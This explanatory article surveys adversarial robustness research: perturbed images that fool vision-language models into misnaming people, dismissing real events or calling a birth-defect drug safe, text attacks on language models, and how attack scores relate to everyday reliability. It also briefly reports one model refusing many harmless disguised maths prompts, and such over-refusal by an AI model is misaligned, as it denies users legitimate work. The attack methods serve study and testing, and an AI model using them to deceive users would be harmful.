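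In another test, the team altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that their embeddings resembled the phrase "fake news", then asked each model five times whether each event was real. GPT-5.4 called the events fake in 67.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. An image-generating version of Gemini 3 had the highest rate, 100%.

These figures are harder to interpret than the identity results. The perturbation leaves visible noise, and a model might call a photograph fake because it looks tampered with. Models shown an original picture next to its altered version could identify which one had been manipulated. Adding random noise of the same size to the photographs would show how many of the "fake" answers came from noise alone. The identity test doesn't have this problem, because noise alone would not lead a model to one particular wrong name.

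The success of an attack depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Almost none of the identity attacks produced the intended name at 4/255, but many more did at 16/255. Other tasks were easier to attack. When asked to choose between two smartwatches, most of the models switched their choice after a 4/255 alteration to the picture of the one they had originally chosen.

Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models can read the text. For medicine packaging, the team needed a change of 32/255, which is easy to see. With that change, five of the six models described an acne drug known to cause birth defects as safe during pregnancy in all five attempts. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the drug and gave the correct warning.

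Zhang and colleagues also looked at what the perturbations contain. When the attack started from random pixels and targeted a phrase about a celebrity smoking, it produced a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. They take this as a sign that the attack adds features of the target that many encoders share, which would explain why it transfers. It also means the changes are sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution pictures.

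### Later models

Researchers have since tested some newer models with stronger transfer attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used an open vision-language model to find the parts of a picture that most affect its description, and concentrated the perturbation there. Against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded up to 93% of the time without any queries to the model under attack, and up to 97% with some. The typical change was less than about 8 steps out of 255. These rates can't be compared directly with the identity results, because they are best cases and count an attack as successful when the model described the attacker's chosen scene.

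*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches small regions of the target picture as well as the whole. In the paper's experiments, it consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and commercial models. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested models as new as GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable, so their results don't show how easily the newest models can be fooled.

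Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the Communications of the ACM article *When Images Fool AI Models* that there had been no significant breakthrough in defences in five years. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose over a similar period, but mostly through more data and larger networks. Robey thinks adversarial training is harder to apply to generative models because of their size and complexity.

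### Would something simpler work as well?

Some critics doubt that attackers need adversarial examples, because simpler manipulations achieve the same ends. An attacker can cover a stop sign with a bag to make a car miss it, and may only need to put misleading text in view of the camera to fool a vision-language model. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes how such text can sway the answers of AI smart glasses.

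Zhang and colleagues accept that this has often been true. They argue that vision-language models change this, because users now ask a model to check pictures they are looking at themselves. A bag over a sign is obvious, but a slightly noisy photograph gives the user no reason to suspect that the model is describing a different scene. This argument is a good reason to take the attack seriously when a person and a model look at the same picture. It is weaker for cars, where nobody compares what the model sees with what a person sees, and it depends on the user not noticing the noise.

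The critics' point is about which method an attacker would choose. It doesn't affect the use of adversarial examples to test reliability, because a model that misidentifies someone after a change of 8/255 has made a real error, even if an attacker would have found an easier way to fool it.

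## Can language models be measured the same way?

Measuring reliability this way for images relies on three things that text lacks. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attack can change them slightly along a gradient. A norm limits the size of the change, and if the limit is small enough, the picture usually keeps its meaning. Each image also has one correct label.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between "good" and "bad". A tester can count how many words an attack changes, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "this was a good movie". Replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word but makes the review negative, so a reliable model should change its answer. Changing one digit in a maths problem can also change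 the right answer, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word without changing it. Many questions also have more than one acceptable answer, so a tester can't simply compare the output with a label.

The definition of robust error still works if a set of permitted rewrites, $S(x)$, replaces the norm:

$$\text{robust error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\Big].$$

Deciding what belongs in the set is hard, and so is searching it. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and many will be ungrammatical or mean something else.

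### Ranking word changes with gradients

Gradients can still guide the search. A network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss varies smoothly with these numbers even though the text can't. Write $e_a$ for the embedding of the current word, $e_b$ for that of a possible replacement, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated rise in the loss from making the swap is

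$$g\cdot(e_b - e_a).$$

Suppose $g$ is (1, −2) and the current word's embedding is (0.5, 0.5). A replacement at (0.6, 0.4) should raise the loss by 0.3, while one at (0.5, 0.9) should lower it by 0.8, so the attack tries the first. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, so the attack can rank every possible swap without running the network on each one.

FGSM uses the same straight-line approximation. When the approximation is poor, an image attack can take smaller steps, which isn't possible when swapping whole words. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each change and keeps several promising combinations of changes.

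Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly used HotFlip to change single characters in news articles. They tested it on a network that read the articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about a South African township changed the network's answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, the network gave wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%, so the changes rarely hid the meaning.

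Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. To keep the meaning the same, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left common words such as "the" alone. One or two swaps under these rules fooled a film review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one case the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review. The 2% is a lower bound on how often harmless rewording can fool the classifier, because the rules also exclude most paraphrases.

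### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Similar embeddings don't guarantee similar meanings, so some benchmarks ask people to check. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, keeps a word-level example only if it passes three tests:

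1. It fools all three of the models used to build the benchmark.
2. It changes no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five human annotators agree on a label, and that label is the original one.

These tests removed about 90% of the examples. On film reviews, the success rate of an attack that swaps in synonyms fell from 95.38% to 8.97% after filtering. The automatic tests, for transfer and for the number of changed words, removed 60 to 80% of the examples. Of those that remained, 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30% because the right answer had changed. The paper's summary attributes the loss to examples that changed the meaning or also misled people, but these account for only part of it. Still, an evaluation without the human check would have counted many errors that the models didn't make.

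The finished benchmark also includes distracting additions and human-written examples that did not go through these tests. Models from 2021 did badly on it. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69, and the best model, DeBERTa, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. About two thirds of the examples were selected because they fooled other models, so these scores are not robust accuracies. A later model could also score well on this fixed set and still be easy to fool with attacks aimed at it.

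### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Adding a sentence avoids some of these problems. If the original question stays intact and the added sentence is irrelevant to it, the right answer can't change. If the question is a maths problem, a program can check the answer.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any maths problem. Their target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. R1 was too slow to attack directly, so they searched on the cheaper DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o rewrote 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, up to 20 times each, and another model judged V3's answers. This produced 574 apparent successes, of which 114 also appeared to work on R1. When the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% of the rewritten problems had kept their original meaning,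 and R1 had made a real error on about 80% of those.

They used the real errors to extract three sentences that fit any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8%.

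The threefold increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 4.5% counts a problem as an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. That gives R1 three chances to fail. Three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would include at least one error 4.4% of the time, though real attempts would do so less often because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. The results for single sentences are a fairer comparison. The question about 175, which is the least irrelevant of the three because it suggests a wrong answer, doubled R1's error rate. The savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the cat fact left it unchanged.

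The sentences had a clearer effect on the length of the answers. Responses were more than twice as long as usual on 16.2% of the altered problems for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1.

### Do newer models still get distracted?

Earlier models did much worse. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered grade-school maths problems on which one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on variants of the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. All the models except GPT-4o mini are newer than GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote 5,673 variants, and automatic checks rejected 1,200. The table gives accuracy in per cent, weighted towards the more heavily altered problems.

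| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant sentences | Extra background | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 85.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 47.2 |

Irrelevant sentences seriously affected only GPT-4o mini. Phi-4-mini solved fewer of the original problems but ignored the distractions. Golsefid also wrote problems with an impossible premise, which a model should point out. The three larger models did so only 7 to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. This is the opposite failure, in which the model doesn't change its behaviour when the right answer changes.

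Models still lose accuracy on harder tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, old chats or misleading passages to 11 benchmarks. Their headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model and a type of average that one very low score can pull down. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.7% to between 81.3% and 83.3% on competition mathematics, and from 84.4% to about 70–72% on graduate-level science questions.

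Typing errors hurt more recent models too. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one random typo in 10% of the words of four benchmarks. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when the typos came from neighbouring keys, while filler such as "um" had little effect on the open models they tested. They argue that a misspelling breaks a familiar token into unusual fragments, which then attract too much of the model's attention. They trace most failures on grade-school maths to typos in the numbers. A typo that turns 25 into 52 changes the problem, so a benchmark of this kind has to leave digits unchanged before wrong answers can be attributed to the model.

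Golsefid measured average performance under changes that nobody had chosen to fool the model, as did Zhu and colleagues. A search can find more damaging changes. *MSCR* (2025) describes an attack that replaces a single word in a maths question and lowers the accuracy of nearly all of the 12 models tested. *Seirênes* (2026) trained a small model to write misleading hints, which typically begin with a valid step and then add a false one. The hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so they transfer between models, much as adversarial images do. But following a false hint about the problem is a different fault from being distracted by an irrelevant remark about cats.

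Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict these results well. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's output. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate on the original programs, at 99.12%, but did much worse on altered ones, whereas Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition problems by reversing words or writing the text in zigzags, and told the models how to undo the disguise. These edits change a huge number of characters but leave the problem the same. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

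### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model can spend more computation on a question by writing out more steps, which might help it notice a distraction. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In the maths tasks, an attacker controlled a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, and used it to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. With more reasoning, the attacker's success rate usually fell, often to near zero, although in some cases it rose at first. More reasoning also helped a version of o1 classify adversarial images. These improvements did not require adversarial training.

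In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but the effect reversed when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the altered input resembles the training data, so already robust models gain the most.

Other experiments found that longer reasoning can make models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and inserted up to five irrelevant mathematical statements into each question. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90% as its reasoning got longer. When DeepSeek R1 answered each question five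 times, its shortest answers to questions with five distractors were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

The R1 result doesn't establish that length causes errors, because the inputs that cause errors may also make the model write more. The Claude result is stronger evidence, since the decline also appeared when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy. But Zhu and colleagues found that in a newer model, GPT-5.4, neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 points with it off.

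Much of the conflict may come from whether the model was told what to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues told it which passage to ignore, so it could use extra reasoning to follow a clear instruction. In the fruit questions, the model had to work out what was irrelevant, and Gema and colleagues saw it try to use everything in the prompt.

### Are these problems harder to study?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacks and defences has become harder in three ways since it moved from image classifiers to language models. Their six case studies include attempts to bypass a model's safety training, where people may disagree about whether an attack has succeeded, and attempts to make a model forget part of what it has learned.

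Adversarial problems are harder to define for language models, because researchers have no agreed limit on changes to the input comparable to 8/255 for images, and often no single correct output. They are harder to solve, because gradients work poorly for searching discrete text. Automatic searches often produce gibberish, and people still find stronger attacks by hand, so designers lack a reliable worst case to train against. They are also harder to evaluate, because testers often rely on another language model to judge the output, and companies update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test. A standard test like AutoAttack needs both an agreed limit and a strong automatic search.

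Part of this criticism does not apply to maths problems, because a program can check the answer. But researchers still choose which changes to permit in each study, and a weak search can still make an unreliable model look reliable.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the work looks messier because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real threats. They agree that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when the problem is vague, but think scientific progress needs narrower questions. Another reply is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack, for which they cite Zaremba and colleagues. Rando and colleagues answer that typical behaviour can improve while the worst case barely changes.

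They recommend well-defined sub-problems, and mention limits on how far an attacker may modify a sentence as one possibility. A maths test could let the attacker add one sentence of at most 20 words, which people would confirm is irrelevant. A problem would count as an error if the attacker finds any such sentence that leads to a wrong answer. Because a language model's answers often vary from run to run, the result would have to be compared with equally many attempts at the unaltered problem. The measured accuracy would be an upper bound, as it is for images.

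## What does the score say about reliability in ordinary use?

Most inputs that a working classifier receives aren't designed to fool it. They may contain camera noise or fog, or be photographs unlike the ones in its training set. An attack searches for the worst input within a limit on how much the original can be changed, so a network could do badly under attack and well in ordinary use, or the reverse. Some researchers argue that both kinds of error have the same source, in which case a low robustness score would also suggest problems in ordinary use. Others have compared hundreds of networks' scores under attack with their scores in ordinary conditions and found that one often predicts the other poorly.

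### The nearest error and the error rate in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are connected to the errors a network makes under random noise. They start from the error set, which is all the inputs the network gets wrong. A test with random noise estimates how much of the space around an image belongs to this set, while an attack estimates the distance from the image to the nearest point in the set.

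For a linear classifier, each of these numbers determines the other. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Along any single direction, including the one that leads straight to the decision boundary, the noise also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the error rate $\mu$ is

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

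where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative bell curve.

Take an error rate of 1% in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself is far longer. On a CIFAR-10 image its typical Euclidean norm is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate on noisy pictures therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original than those pictures are. (Randomised smoothing uses the same formula to certify a radius.)

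Real networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong answer at only 0.024, so an estimate based on the error rate for one wrong class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

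*Robustness of classifiers*, which supplied the √n rule for linear classifiers, extends that rule to networks whose boundaries curve only gently and to perturbations that are mostly random. When an attack on the ImageNet network VGG-19 could use only a random hundredth of the available directions, the formula predicted that it would need a perturbation ten times as long as an unrestricted attack. The measured length was on average 1.04 times that prediction. In another test, the network labelled a photograph "pineapple" after a faint mixture of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" was hidden in it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise and found that it accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

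### Which way does the inference run?

Part of this connection is a theorem. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around an image causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. This is the earlier geometric result for inputs that follow bell curves, applied to the noisy copies.

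The theorem guarantees that a network that makes errors on noisy pictures also has adversarial examples, at least for the noisy pictures. It does not guarantee the converse, because an error could lie in a thin region that an attack finds but random noise almost never hits. Inferring ordinary unreliability from a low robustness score therefore relies on the finding that real decision boundaries are nearly flat.

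Even with a perfectly flat boundary, the network's reliability depends on how noisy ordinary use is. Suppose the nearest error is at a distance of 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the network misclassifies 2.3% of noisy copies. If the standard deviation is 0.04, about ten steps out of 255, it misclassifies roughly one copy in 3.5 million. An attacker can easily fool this network, but its owner might never see mild noise cause a mistake.

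Testers can also measure the effect of noise directly. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times and report an error level that the network stays below with 95% probability. The method uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the result.

They divide the result by the error on clean inputs and plot it against the noise level. For a network that classifies MNIST digits, the ratio reached 2 when the noise was about 0.15 times each pixel's own standard deviation. For a network that diagnoses heart disease, it was still below 2 at a noise level of 1. The ratio makes the heart disease network look better than it should, because that network's error on clean inputs was already 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for the digit network. Even when doubled, the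 digit network's error was much lower.

### Blur, fog and contrast

ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart CIFAR-10-C apply 15 or more types of corruption, including blur, fog and heavy compression as well as noise, at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
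|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| With added noise (0.1) | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training improved the average by 4.6 points, which supports the idea of a shared weakness. But it made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. A network that has learned to ignore small differences between pixels may also ignore the faint differences that remain in a low-contrast picture.

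*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives a general reason for such results. Worst-case robustness sets a lower limit on robustness to random noise, but not on robustness to natural changes that the attack's norm measures badly. Fog may alter every pixel by far more than 8/255 and still leave the object easy to recognise.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 is an extreme case. It seems to have learned to turn grey pixels black or white, which removes small perturbations but not large ones. When Ford and colleagues blackened or whitened random pixels with "pepper" noise, the network got 27.5% of the digits right, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of 0.3, it got 78.2% right, compared with 96.9%.

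Noise tests are a useful check on robustness claims, and a defence's designers can run one in minutes. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

Corruption scores can mislead too. An ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of pictures correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise when the test program added the noise in memory. Its accuracy fell to 10% on the published version of the same test, where JPEG compression had slightly altered the pictures.

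### Photographs from another source

Corruptions are still artificial. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks on unaltered photographs from new sources in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. For example, a network that falls from 90% to 76% on the new photographs is still more accurate than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it has lost 14 percentage points instead of 5.

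They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test, using 78 ordinary networks. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Standard accuracy predicted ordinary networks' accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set collected in the same way as the first. Effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy beyond that prediction, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. In this comparison, a PGD robustness score added nothing to what standard accuracy already predicted. The attacks used budgets of at most 2/255, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

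Adversarial training did better on two other tests. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst frame in a short stretch of video, where neighbouring frames look almost identical to people. This resembles an attack, except that the perturbations occur naturally. Adversarially trained networks beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But they started from lower accuracy, and ResNet-50 networks with this training still classified fewer of the worst frames correctly than the same design without it. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, adversarial training raised one network's actual accuracy by 5.7 points.

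ImageNet-A was built by searching downloaded, labelled photographs for ones that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The collection is therefore hardest for networks that make the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and a low score on it doesn't give a network's failure rate on new photographs.

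### Does robustness itself carry over?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 networks on both ordinary test images and shifted images, which included corrupted images and photographs from other sources. For most kinds of shift, robust accuracy on the ordinary images predicted robust accuracy on the shifted ones, with a straight line usually explaining over 90% of the variation. Croce and colleagues had seen the same positive relationship among RobustBench's networks.

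Robust accuracy on shifted images was predictable, but it was not high. On average, it was 18 points lower than on ordinary images for CIFAR-10 and 27 points lower for ImageNet. If the trend continued, a network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would reach only 43% on shifted ones. Ten more points of robust accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of about one point on foggy images.

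Robust accuracy did not predict plain accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images, and predicted it only weakly on ImageNet. These four CIFAR-10 networks show how much the scores can differ. All figures are percentages. Attacks are at 8/255 except in the last column, which averages results over six attacks that differ from the usual one.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under other attacks |
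|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| One-step adversarial training | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

CARD-Deck led RobustBench's separate ranking for common corruptions. It was the most accurate of the four on shifted images, but an attacker could fool it on almost every image.

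### Attacks of another kind

The other attacks in the last column include some with a larger max-norm budget or a Euclidean budget, small shifts in pixel positions, and colour changes. Robustness to one norm budget predicted robustness to other norm budgets and to colour changes fairly well. It hardly predicted robustness to shifted pixels, or to one attack that limits how different the picture looks instead of how much the pixel values change.

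Training against several attacks at once is the obvious response, but it involves a trade-off. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and a ResNet-50 trained on the average loss from four attacks. Accuracy under attacks outside the norm budgets rose from 19.1% to 25.0%, while robust accuracy at the usual budget fell from 49.4% to 39.9%. The gain overstates the improvement against unfamiliar attacks, because two of the test attacks were also used in training.

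A much smaller departure from the standard test may be enough to cause errors. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, computed an FGSM perturbation and slightly transformed it before adding it to the picture. Networks that had withstood both AutoAttack and ordinary FGSM were vulnerable to the transformed perturbation. If that perturbation stays within the budget, AutoAttack has missed errors and the network's score is too high. If it exceeds the budget, the score may be correct but cover less than readers assume.

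### Do small budgets match real threats?

In 2018, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues objected that tests restricted to changes of small norm match few real threats, because an attacker can usually submit any input. If a classifier already makes mistakes on natural pictures, the attacker can copy one of those without using gradients. Ford and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from corrupted images, arguing that a system that fails in random noise is already insecure, whatever its score under PGD.

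Carlini and colleagues reply that passing a small-budget test is a minimum requirement for resisting realistic attackers. This argument is convincing for a malware filter or a content filter, where someone controls the input and is trying to cause errors. It is less convincing for everyday reliability, because CARD-Deck fails the test completely and still handles fog and blur better than networks that pass.

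The requirement is useful for more than security. A network has a fault if its answer changes when a picture is altered but still looks the same, even if no camera ever produces that alteration.

### How do people compare?

People are far harder to fool with small perturbations than neural networks are, but they are not immune. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some pictures altered by up to 8/255. People are also more vulnerable when they see a picture only very briefly. On random distortions, the best networks do as well as people.

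*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests networks on unfamiliar inputs, because the web pictures in modern training sets already contain blur, noise and compression. The paper introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen students viewed distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and assigned each one to one of 16 classes, giving 11,400 answers. The best networks matched or beat the best students.

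The researchers picked distortions that would challenge people as well as networks, so the result doesn't mean that networks match people on every kind of distortion. But it weakens one argument for adversarial testing, that adversarial errors are a symptom of generally poor vision. Models of the same broad types still give wrong answers after perturbations that people barely notice.

### Reading a low score, a high score and a difference

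A robust accuracy near zero means that almost every image has errors within the budget around it, and that anyone who controls the pixels can probably find them. It doesn't measure how often the network fails in ordinary use. Nearly every network with ordinary training scores close to zero at 8/255, however reliable it is in ordinary use, so the score can't be used to rank them. The distance to the nearest error is more informative. A tester can use it in the linear formula to get a rough estimate of the error rate at the expected noise level, then check that estimate by testing the network on noisy images.

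If the attack was sound, a high score means the network will classify most images correctly under any disturbance within the budget, including random ones. For disturbances outside the budget, it gives some reason to expect the network to handle noise and blur, but no reason to expect it to handle fog or low contrast. Robust accuracy is also likely to be lower on photographs from a new source.

When two networks differ in robust accuracy, the gap usually persists on shifted images if the attack stays the same. The first network in the table leads the one with one-step training in robust accuracy by 27.4 points on ordinary test images and by 19.1 on shifted ones. The order can reverse under a different kind of attack, as it does between the first network and the one with hypersphere embedding. If nobody is likely to attack a system, accuracy on images like the ones it will receive is the better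 basis for choosing between two networks.
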